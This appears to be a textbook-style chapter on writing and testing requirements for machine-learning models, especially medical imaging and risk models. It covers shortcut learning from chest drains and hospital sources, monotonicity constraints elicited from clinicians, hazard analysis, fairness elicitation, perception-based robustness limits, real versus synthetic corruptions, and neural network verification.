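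In the third case, from the early months of the pandemic, several research groups built COVID-19 detectors from positive and negative X-rays from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the negatives from ChestX-ray14. A model could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict which patients had COVID-19. The models did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

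DeGrave and colleagues then took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small markers that show the left or right side of the body. The swap multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four raised the odds more. A team with such data needs a contrastive test like this as well as a shifted test on outside images, because a model can pass the shifted test for the wrong reason. Patient positioning also differed between positives and negatives in the Spanish images, so a model that relied on it could keep some of its performance there.

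The fourth case involves patient records. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. In the records, this was true. Doctors had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died:

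$$\text{asthma} \rightarrow \text{intensive care} \rightarrow \text{survival}$$

A hospital that used the prediction to send patients with asthma home would remove the care that had made it accurate. A stratified test on past patients with asthma would not reveal this problem, because they had also received intensive care. Because of this history, the model needs a contrastive test with an expected direction: changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a record must not lower the predicted risk. Doctors have to supply that expectation, because the data contradict it.

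The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided not to use them on patients because, although it could have corrected for asthma, it could not tell what else the networks had learned. Later work supported this concern. When Caruana and colleagues fitted a more readable model to one of the project's datasets, chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspect the same cause as for asthma.

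### What the records contain

The five questions are only useful if somebody wrote down the answers. Datasheets for datasets, first proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2018, is a template in which a dataset's creators record why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it suits and who maintains it. STANDING Together, a set of international recommendations for health data, focuses more on people. It recommends documenting which groups the data include or leave out, how the collectors recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and what biases they know of.

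The large public X-ray collections ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert do not record whether a drain is present, so *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) and *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) both trained a second model to label drains. The detector for ChestX-ray14 was right on 97.1% of its test images. The one for CheXpert had an AUC of 0.84 on just 60 images, so the researchers discarded every image on which it was unsure.

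As a result, even basic facts about the data are uncertain. A radiologist who labelled the ChestX-ray14 test images for Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a drain in 80% of the collapsed lungs. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* by Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used labels from non-experts and reported 63%. The two papers may also have divided the collection differently.

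Recorded facts can be wrong too. Pedersen and colleagues found incorrect ages in ChestX-ray14. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, they found patients with conflicting entries for sex, duplicate images and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. In the pneumonia records, about 91% of patients had a heart rate of 0, which meant either that it was normal or that nobody had measured it. An analyst has to know what a blank or a zero means in a field before writing any requirement that involves it.

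### The history of the X-ray model's data

The hospital group's engineers interview the staff who ran the archive and the radiologists who wrote the reports. Their answers lead to the following list:

| Question | Answer | Suspected failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the collectors include? | Adults, without the X-rays whose reports were uncertain | The model does badly on borderline cases | Stratified: sensitivity on borderline cases, labelled by a panel |
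| Which instrument? | Mostly fixed scanners, with portable ones in intensive care | The model treats a grainy image as a sign of a collapsed lung | Shifted: R1, and false flags on portable scanners |
| Who labelled? | Radiologists who had the patient's notes | Some labels reflect the notes more than the image | Radiologists relabel the test images without the notes |
| What had staff already done? | Most patients with a collapsed lung had a drain | The model looks for the drain | Contrastive: R3. Stratified: sensitivity without a drain |
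| What differs in use? | Half of the training images show a collapsed lung, compared with 5% in use | The model's scores are too high | Calibration on a sample with the usual 5% |

Two of these answers expose weaknesses in the requirements. R1 sets a minimum sensitivity on portable scanners, but a model that treats graininess as a sign of disease would easily meet it, because it would flag more portable images with or without disease. The group's limit on false flags could miss this because it covers all scanners together, so the group decides to check that limit separately on portable images.

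The drains also distort the results of R1 and R2. Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of treated and untreated cases, just as it does on the mix of large and small collapses. If 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test data have a drain, a model with an overall sensitivity of 0.88 could be missing two in five untreated patients. With enough test images, it would still pass R1. If more men than women had drains, R2 could fail even if the model performed equally well on men and women with the same drain status. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) guards against a similar distortion by testing every demographic group on the same mix of findings and labels. The hospital group more simply measures R1 and R2 only on X-rays taken before anyone inserted a drain.

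### What provenance cannot reveal

A history that looks clean is weak evidence that the data are safe. DeGrave and colleagues also trained models on positive and negative images from a single region of Spain, published by one research team, expecting fewer shortcuts. Those models also did well on held-out images but badly on images from other sources. The negatives had come from one hospital and the positives from several, over different periods.

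Testing the dataset directly can help reveal shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used detectors for particular cues, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether they could separate the positive images from the negative ones. The detectors could do this in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the cues that the detectors were built to find.

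A history also cannot show whether a particular model uses a shortcut that the data offer. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, with a simple classifier added on top. On ChestX-ray14, its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier studies. The smaller gap does not show that MedCLIP relies less on drains, because the comparison differed from the one in those studies. The group with drains included 10,494 images without a collapsed lung, and a drain cannot help a model to rank images that all have one. The drain labels for those images also came from another model and were sometimes wrong.

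Failures are hardest to anticipate when they involve features that nobody recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that splitting test data by recorded attributes cannot find a weakness caused by an unrecorded quality of the image. Some weaknesses have little to do with how the data was collected. For example, a model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

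Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the drain problem from the model's mistakes rather than from the dataset's documentation. A radiologist looked through the mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed had no drain. The team then tried to automate the search by grouping images that the model represented in similar ways and comparing the groups' error rates. Among the images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The same method failed to separate the known subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. Even where it works, a person still has to look at the images and recognise what they have in common.

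## Getting requirements from people who know the field

Teams want to hear about problems like the chest drains before training, but people do not always state what they expect. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists in the software that cars use to sense their surroundings. As these systems gained abilities such as predicting where objects will move, people came to expect a certain speed and confidence from them. Often nobody wrote these expectations down, so testers had no criteria to test against.

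A survey can collect rules about which way a prediction should move when an input changes, a hazard checklist can identify conditions that might make a model perform badly, and a workshop can reveal harms that the engineers have not thought of.

### Asking which way a prediction should move

Vallon and colleagues, whose two prostate cancer models broke a rule about cancer stage, got their rules by surveying five clinicians. Their data covered 85,432 US patients treated with surgery or radiation, and the models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years later. For each feature, the clinicians said how an increase would affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. The researchers looked for features where most of the clinicians agreed that the effect always went in one direction, then discussed these with their main clinical collaborator.

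Nine features remained, and for all nine an increase should lower survival. They were age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, two grades of how abnormal the cells look (the Gleason patterns), and PSA, a protein in the blood that prostate tumours often raise. Each gave a monotonicity requirement, meaning that the prediction may move in only one direction as the feature rises. If $v$ and $v'$ are two values of the feature and $r$ stands for the patient's other features, then

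$$f(v', r) \le f(v, r) \quad \text{whenever } v' > v$$

The researchers checked this with partial dependence plots. To draw one for cancer stage, they gave every patient in the test set the lowest stage, whatever their real one, and averaged the model's predictions. They then repeated this for each higher stage and plotted the averages. With $n$ test patients, the height of the curve at value $v$ is

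$$\bar{f}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, r_i)$$

A curve that rises anywhere breaks the rule. The unconstrained model was trained on data from 68,345 patients, but its curves for tumour stage, PSA and the secondary Gleason pattern all rose in places. Some of the rises were at values that many patients had, so a shortage of data does not fully explain them.

The researchers then trained a second model with the nine rules as constraints, which XGBoost allows. Its curves followed the rules, and both models had an AUC of 0.77. In a further comparison with training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, the constrained model did better with 100 or 200 patients and about equally well with more. Enforcing the rules therefore did not reduce held-out performance, but the researchers could not have told from the held-out score that the first model broke them.

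Asking experts to choose between two models may not replace the survey. Vallon and colleagues tried this with six clinicians, who each reviewed 36 patients (216 in total). For each patient, the clinician saw a bar chart for each model, showing the five features that contributed most to its prediction, and picked the better chart. The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. They were more likely to choose it when the two models' explanations differed more (p = 0.031).

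Each patient went to only one clinician, so the experiment cannot show how far clinicians agree with each other. The bar charts may also partly explain the result, since they show how much a feature contributed for one patient, not what would happen if that feature changed. Still, the result supports asking experts for the rule and using a computer to find violations.

### What an average curve can hide

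A partial dependence plot can look fine while the model breaks the rule for many individuals. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) gives an artificial example with 1,000 cases. For about half of them, the outcome rose by 5 for each unit increase in a feature, and for the rest it fell by 5. A model learned both patterns, but its partial dependence plot was almost flat because they cancelled out. An individual conditional expectation plot avoids this problem by drawing a separate curve for each individual.

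*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) turned the same idea into a contrastive test. The model predicted whether bladder cancer would return, using data from 435 patients in a UK trial. For each patient, the researchers changed one feature to the next-worse value found in the data, kept the others the same and checked whether the predicted risk fell. It fell in 74.3% of cases when they raised the tumour stage, and in 90.2% when they added carcinoma in situ, a flat but aggressive growth.

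An average curve would probably show failures that common. It could easily hide the failure for the number of tumours, where an increase lowered the predicted risk in 19.7% of cases, by as much as 11.9 percentage points. A requirement should therefore constrain both the shape of the average curve and the share of patients whose prediction moves the wrong way.

A model that meets a requirement for every patient in a dataset can still violate it for other patients. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) warns that violations can exist at combinations of features that simple plots don't show. *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) searches for violations automatically. It builds a simpler model that imitates the original, finds violations in the imitation with verification software, and uses them to generate further test inputs. Constraints like those Vallon and colleagues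 used make this search unnecessary, because they rule out violations for every possible patient.

Changing one feature at a time can also produce impossible patient records. In the prostate study, the overall stage group depends on some of the other eight features, so raising the tumour stage alone can produce a contradictory record. Abbas and colleagues left out combined features of this kind, partly because a model could use them to get around the constraints.

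### When the rule and the data disagree

The bladder cancer model reflected a pattern in the trial data. The cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta, the least advanced, and in 28.4% at stage T1. Abbas and colleagues think the most likely reason is that doctors treated the more advanced cancers more aggressively, but the trial had no separate measure of treatment to confirm this.

If they are right, the experts meant that worse disease is more dangerous under the same treatment, while the data reflected what happened under the treatment each patient received. The lower prediction might be accurate for planning check-ups after the usual treatment, but using it to decide who gets intensive treatment could be as dangerous as using the prediction that asthma protects pneumonia patients. A survey question should therefore specify whether treatment stays the same, and the team should choose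 the version that matches how people will use the model.

Constraints stopped the bladder model's predicted risk from falling as tumour stage rose, and its AUC rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.723. But they did not make the model predict higher risk at higher stages. Stage dropped to a median importance rank of 17th among 18 features, so the model barely used it. Requiring that risk not fall is weaker than requiring that it rise, because a model can meet the weaker requirement even if its predicted risk doesn't change with stage.

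Sometimes an expert's rule is true only on average. The clinicians in the prostate study expected a higher PSA to mean worse survival. *Age and Prostate-Specific Antigen Level Prior to Diagnosis Predict Risk of Death* likewise reports that, among 230,081 US veterans with prostate cancer, a higher PSA before diagnosis predicted a higher risk of dying from the disease in every age group.

Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of survival in patients with low vs. intermediate prostate-specific antigen concentrations*, studied 233,554 patients with a PSA of 10 or less and found an exception to the clinicians' expectation that a lower PSA goes with a lower death rate. Among patients with the most abnormal cells (a Gleason score of 8 to 10), those with a PSA of 4 or less had a death rate 18% to 35% higher than those with a PSA between 4 and 10, depending on the tumour stage. One suggested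 explanation is that some very aggressive tumours produce little PSA. The expected pattern held among patients with a Gleason score of 6 or 7 and the earliest tumour stage, where the low-PSA group had a death rate 9% lower.

A model constrained to follow the general rule could therefore make overly optimistic predictions for some of the sickest patients. A better requirement would apply the rule only to PSA levels above 4, or exempt patients with a high Gleason score.

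Held-out performance can expose a badly wrong set of rules. When Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, the model did significantly worse at every size of training set. Held-out performance is much less likely to expose a narrow exception to a rule. Only 4,189 of Mei and colleagues' patients, or 1.8%, had both a low PSA and a high Gleason score, so wrong predictions for them might hardly change the AUC. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents a way to enforce such rules and acknowledges that people could use it to impose rules that should not hold. Before adopting a rule, a team should ask the experts which patients it does not apply to, and check the rule against outcomes in those groups.

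### When experts disagree with each other

With five clinicians, a majority can be three against two. A vote settles what to do but discards the minority's reasons, and the minority may know of an exception like the one for PSA.

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the test under each expert's assumptions. If the model fails under all of them, the experts do not need to agree, because the model has a problem whichever assumptions are right. If it fails under only some, the team has to find out which assumptions are right.

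They demonstrated this on a score that the UK introduced in 2018 to help decide who receives a donated liver. Part of the score predicts how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and a longer prediction lowers the patient's priority. Developing cancer should not lengthen the prediction, but experts could reasonably disagree about what else to change in a patient's record when adding cancer. The researchers tried changing nothing else, changing blood results too, and raising the chance of kidney trouble and a hospital stay.

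The test used 1,000 simulated patients aged 30 to 80. After a correction for the number of tests, the prediction broke the rule under at least one set of assumptions for 99.9% of the youngest patients, 12% of those aged 40 to 59 and 74% of those over 60. The assumptions made a large difference in the middle group, where the rate before the correction was about 10% when blood results changed and over 50% under each of the other two sets of assumptions.

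The hospital group can handle a dispute about R1 in the same way. Suppose some radiologists want the model to flag every collapsed lung, while others care only about large collapses, because small ones often heal without treatment. The model described earlier finds large collapses more reliably than small ones. If only large collapses count, its sensitivity is 0.95. If all collapses count, it still meets the 0.85 threshold where four in five are large, but not where only half are, so there the definition determines whether the model passes. The radiologists should agree on a definition before anyone sees the results, or they may be tempted to pick the one that lets the model pass.

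### Listing what could go wrong

Rules about which way a prediction should move when an input changes suit records with named features. Nobody can say how brightening a single pixel should affect a prediction, so it is more useful for image experts to list the conditions that might cause errors.

One way to do this is hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts and list the properties of each part. They then combine every property with guide words such as "more", "less" and "other than", and ask what each combination could mean. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source suggests an overexposed image. The guide words prompt people to consider situations they would not have thought of otherwise.

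Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), applied this to computer vision. They divided the process into seven parts, from the light source to the algorithm, with 52 properties. Pairing each property with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations to consider. At least three people worked through each part, then compared and merged their findings. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and produced 947 entries.

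They kept a combination if at least one analyst found a sensible meaning for it, whereas Vallon and colleagues required a majority. Both choices make sense, because an unnecessary hazard adds one test for the team to run, while a wrong rule can make the model worse.

Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the hazards mattered for programs that judge distance from a pair of images. Six experts picked out 289 relevant entries, and the best of three standard test datasets contained examples of only 76. Six programs made between 1.05 and 2.23 times as many errors in the areas the experts had marked as hazardous as in the images overall. Randomly placed boxes of the same size showed no such increase, so the experts had identified places that were difficult for the programs.

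The list later grew to 1,470 entries. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) kept the 954 that a change to a single image could represent, dropping those about the algorithm, the number of cameras or timing. They then checked 50 ready-made image changes from two software collections and found that 45 matched a hazard. After removing duplicates and changes they could not vary smoothly, they had eight to test, including blur, frost and brightness. They used experiments with people to decide how much of each change a model should tolerate. Eight changes cover only a small part of the 954 hazards, so a team that relies on ready-made tools should record which hazards it has not tested.

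For the X-ray model, a radiologist, a radiographer and an engineer could produce entries like these:

| Part | Property | Guide word | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Position | Other than | The patient lies flat, so trapped air rises to the front of the chest and the lung's edge may not show | Stratified: sensitivity for patients lying flat |
| Patient | Lines in the image | As well as | A fold of skin looks like the edge of a lung | Stratified: false flags on images with skin folds |
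| Scanner | Exposure | Less | The image is grainy | Contrastive: add grain and check whether the flag changes |
| Software | Sharpening | More | An update exaggerates edges | Shifted: images processed with the new version |

Such a list needs regular review. Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees described how new sensors change the resolution and range that requirements were written for, and a new X-ray scanner could do the same.

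### Bringing in affected people and mixed teams

Technical experts may not know how a model's errors affect people. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, describe several ways to find fairness requirements, including sessions in which specialists and affected people turn principles into testable statements. They also say there is little evidence on how a development team's make-up influences its reasoning about fairness, a question their own experiment addresses.

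Researchers put 54 software students into 27 random pairs and gave each pair 24 proposed features for a system that helps a bank approve loans. Eight features promoted fairness, eight risked discrimination and eight were neutral. One of the risky ones flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. The pairs rated each feature from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). The researchers then compared the 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 in which neither did.

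| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs rejected about one more risky feature, but the other pairs gave top priority to more of the fair features. The combined scores differ by only 0.42 out of 16. The extra rejections came mostly from features that the other pairs gave middling ratings, and both groups gave top priority to roughly 1.4 risky features per pair.

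The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small. They decided to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, when they saw that it divided the pairs about evenly, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The study therefore gives only weak support for the claim in the paper's title. It shows more clearly that both kinds of pairs missed many of the risks. Even the diverse pairs failed to reject almost three of the eight risky features, so a mixed team still needs a systematic method, such as a checklist.

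The reviewers who sorted the features into fair, risky and neutral beforehand came from software engineering, human-computer interaction and the social sciences. They needed three rounds of discussion and rewording to agree on all 24 features. A team that skips this discussion may believe it has agreed on a requirement when its members understand the wording differently.

At the hospital group's workshop, a former patient with a curved spine asks whether the model will work on chests like theirs. None of the engineers had considered this. The group turns the question into a draft requirement that sensitivity for patients with a marked spinal curve be no more than 5 percentage points below that for other patients. The group has taken the measure and the figure from R2 and will have to decide whether they are right for this case. The archive has no field for spinal curves, so a radiologist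 must label the test images that show one before the requirement can be tested.

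## Robustness requirements and their tests

The hospital group uses hazard lists and workshops to identify changes to test for, such as grain, new scanners and patients lying flat. A robustness requirement also has to state how large a change the model must tolerate and what counts as tolerating it.

### How large a change to allow

Image software can add grain, blur or frost at a chosen strength, but its settings are a poor basis for a requirement because the same setting can affect two images very differently. Extra brightness, for example, may reveal an object in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore took eight changes from the hazard list for computer vision and measured each by its effect on what a person can see.

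Their measure, called visual change, combines two existing scores of image quality, both of which compare a changed image $x'$ with its original $x$. VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio) is infinite when people cannot see the difference. VIF (visual information fidelity) is 1 for a perfect copy, falls towards 0 as the image gets worse, and rises above 1 if the change improves it. Visual change is then

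$$
\Delta_v(x,x') =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1\\
1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

To find out how much visual change people tolerate, the researchers recruited about 2,000 participants online. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, and the participant said whether it showed a car. For each of the eight changes, the researchers made 1,000 altered photographs that covered the whole range of visual change. Five people judged each altered photograph and five judged its original, which gave 80,000 answers. The researchers then sorted the answers by visual change and looked for the point where people did significantly worse than on the originals. They did this once for correct answers and once for unchanged answers:

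| Change | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |

(For brightness, the paper's text gives slightly different limits, 0.80 and 0.86.)

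These limits hold only for one task and one kind of image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, both limits for frost dropped to 0.61. The hospital group could not use these limits for its X-rays. VIF scores the whole image, so a slight blur could erase the thin line at a lung's edge and barely change the score. The group would have to repeat the experiment with radiologists and X-rays, adding grain until the radiologists began to miss collapsed lungs.

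Researchers can also judge by eye, which takes less work. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), a study of models that outline brain tumours, set its upper limits on damage by inspecting previews of the damaged scans. The limits are one team's opinion, but the study lists the exact settings, so others can challenge them.

Many benchmarks use fixed settings instead. The best known, ImageNet-C (Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, 2019), applies artificial damage at five preset strengths to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 categories. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this practice with datasets for judging image quality, where the levels of damage are spaced according to the differences people can see.

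Tests that use preset strengths can miss part of the range of visual change. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 14 changes and 7,718 participants. They found that ImageNet-C covers 56% of the range for Gaussian blur and 44% for frost. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, so it hardly tests mild noise. Two models with almost equal ImageNet-C scores for noise differed when the test covered the whole range.

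### A minimum score or an unchanged answer

Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of requirement. Correctness-preservation means that, within the range people tolerate, the model is right at least as often on changed images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation means that the model gives a changed image the same answer as its original, whether or not that answer is right. For a classifier with correct label $y$, and with $t_c$ and $t_p$ as the two limits from the experiment:

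$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Correctness:}\quad & \Pr\big(f(x')=y \mid \Delta_v \le t_c\big) \ge \Pr\big(f(x)=y\big)\\
\text{Prediction:}\quad & \Pr\big(f(x')=f(x) \mid \Delta_v \le t_p\big) \ge \Pr\big(f(x')=f(x) \mid \Delta_v \le \varepsilon\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ separates the very mildest changes from the rest. Without it, the required share of unchanged answers would be 100%, since a model always gives the same answer for an identical image. When frost causes a visual change of at most 0.84, the model's accuracy must not drop. For visual changes up to 0.91, its answers must stay as stable as they are under barely visible frost.

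Prediction-preservation needs no labels, so a team can test it on any images it has. However, a model can miss a collapsed lung in both the clear and the grainy image and still pass. That model also meets correctness-preservation, as does one that is right equally often on both sets of images but about different patients. Correctness-preservation only compares the model's accuracy on the two sets, so a model that recognises 60% of cars in both clear and frosted photographs meets it. R1 avoids this by requiring a sensitivity of at least 0.85.

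R1 could not require the model's answer to stay the same across scanner types. Testing that would require two images of the same patient at the same moment, one from each type of scanner, and hospitals do not take such pairs. Requiring an unchanged answer is suitable for changes that software can make to an existing image, such as added grain.

Some requirements on pairs of inputs apply in only one direction. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2022) presents NOMOS, a language for writing such requirements as a condition on the inputs followed by a condition on the outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a model that classifies a blurred image correctly must also classify the sharp original correctly, but it may classify the original correctly and get the blurred image wrong. The paper's testing tool found about 22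 distinct violations in a model that reads handwritten digits.

### What the tests found in 13 models

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The models trained on ImageNet came close, losing 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, while those trained on CIFAR-10 lost 0.8 to 8.0 points.

The rule for passing was very strict. Let $\hat{\Delta}$ be the estimated drop in accuracy and $\hat{\sigma}$ its standard error. A model passed only if

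$$\hat{\Delta} + 1.645\,\hat{\sigma} \le 0$$

The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, dropped by 0.0045 under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.0061. This makes the left side 0.0145, so the model failed. A model that was exactly as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones would pass only about one time in twenty, so a model would have to be more accurate on noisy images to pass reliably. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that matching people may seem too hard, but keep the requirement so that the comparison with people is fair. A team deciding on a release should instead state how large a drop it will accept, such as the 2% in R3.

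The tests revealed a weakness that benchmark accuracy had not shown. One CIFAR-10 model, RLATAugMixNoJSD, ranked second of seven for accuracy on compressed images but last for keeping its answers unchanged. It kept 93.7% of its answers under compression, compared with 99.9% under the mildest compression.

The other gaps in the paper are less convincing. The ImageNet model that ranked first for accuracy under noise ranked second to last for stability, but the best and worst of the six models differed by only 0.13 points in stability. ResNet-50's standard error on that measure was 0.45 points, so the ranking could easily be chance. The paper's text also ranks a model called RLAT last on compressed images, but its table ranks it fifth of seven for correctness and first for stability.

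### Artificial changes and new places

Artificial damage is useful for testing because the same image exists with and without the change, so nothing else can explain a drop in performance. However, the result may not predict how the model performs on images taken in real fog or by a real scanner.

D'Amour and colleagues ran an early example of both kinds of test on 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers, which they had trained with different random seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on the most heavily pixelated photographs in ImageNet-C, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Models that did well on one kind of damage did not reliably do well on another, so every change named in a requirement needs its own test.

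D'Amour and colleagues also used ObjectNet, a collection of new photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The models scored 25.9% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet two of these models typically disagreed on 51% of the photographs, compared with 25% of ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object.

Later models are more robust, but the gap with people had not closed by 2024. Shen and colleagues compared 21 models with human participants, and none matched people's accuracy across the whole range of Gaussian noise, but the best three beat people when the noise was extremely heavy.

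For evidence on whether artificial tests predict real performance, the most direct source is Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene and tested them on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across models, the average artificial score had a correlation of 0.759 with the real score. Single conditions varied much more:

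| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Performance on artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than performance on artificial fog did. Performance on artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well, even though the two look different to a person. A team therefore cannot judge an artificial test by how realistic its images look.

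Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial damage is a reliable stand-in when comparing models. Because this conclusion rests on a correlation, it applies only to which models do better than others. A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 on artificially grainy X-rays may be below 0.85 on images from a portable scanner. The brain tumour study is more cautious, describing its artificial damage as no substitute for data from "genuinely unseen cohorts".

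An option between these two is to change the physical conditions on purpose. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes a dataset of 192,000 photographs taken with a real camera on a test rig, under varied lighting and camera settings. A hospital could similarly X-ray an artificial chest, known as a phantom, at several exposures. The images would contain real grain but would not show a real patient.

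The hospital group tests with artificial grain during development because these tests are easy to repeat and help to locate weaknesses. It uses only real portable X-rays to decide whether the model meets R1.

### Combinations and the worst condition

Real conditions also occur together. A patient may be lying flat under a portable scanner set to a low exposure, and the model might handle each of these alone but not all three. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose a way to list such combinations for car cameras, based on situation coverage. This measures how many of the possible situations the tests have included, rather than how much of a program's code they have run.

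Experts first list what can degrade the camera's images and give each factor a few states, such as no scratch, a light scratch and a heavy scratch on the lens. They also note which factors occur together. They then make a grid with one row for each possible combination of states. Finally, they write each row into a requirement that the model must meet its performance target in that situation.

Shahbeigi and colleagues list 22 factors in five types, such as wear, use and environment. Six factors to do with use have 144 combinations, and removing those that contradict the experts' notes leaves 108. The other four types have 72, 36, 12 and 24, for a total of 252. The total stays small because the method combines factors only within a type. For example, a scratched lens counts as use and low light as environment, so no combination includes both. Combining factors across all five types would produce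 about 80 million combinations. The researchers leave the choice of the most important situations to future work and have not yet tested the method on a model.

For R1, the hospital group can test a full grid, meaning every combination of conditions. It has two models of portable scanner, patients either sit up or lie flat, and the exposure is either normal or low, which makes eight combinations. A radiographer checks that all eight occur in practice.

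The group reports sensitivity for each condition as well as the average, because the average could hide a failure in one condition. Averaging over different strengths of a change also hides differences, since *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that model rankings can shift as the change gets stronger. In Agnihotri and colleagues' study, a model's worst result across the artificial changes predicted its real performance slightly better than its average result did.

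The worst result is also the one most affected by chance. If the true sensitivity is 0.88 in all eight conditions and the group has 20 collapsed lungs in each, there is an even chance that at least one condition will show a sensitivity of 0.75 or lower. A low figure in one condition is therefore a reason to collect more images there before concluding that the model is at fault.

### What a proof can guarantee

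A test checks some of the images within a permitted range of changes. Formal verification tries to prove something about all of them. In its usual form, the analyst takes one image $x^*$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

$$f(x) = f(x^*) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The requirement is that the answer stays the same under any change to the pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and as complete if it can prove every true one.

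*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that compares verifiers. The competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, although some of the problems allow only a single pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind most recent large models, are harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The permitted change is 1/255 per pixel, which is one step on the usual brightness scale and too small for a person to notice.

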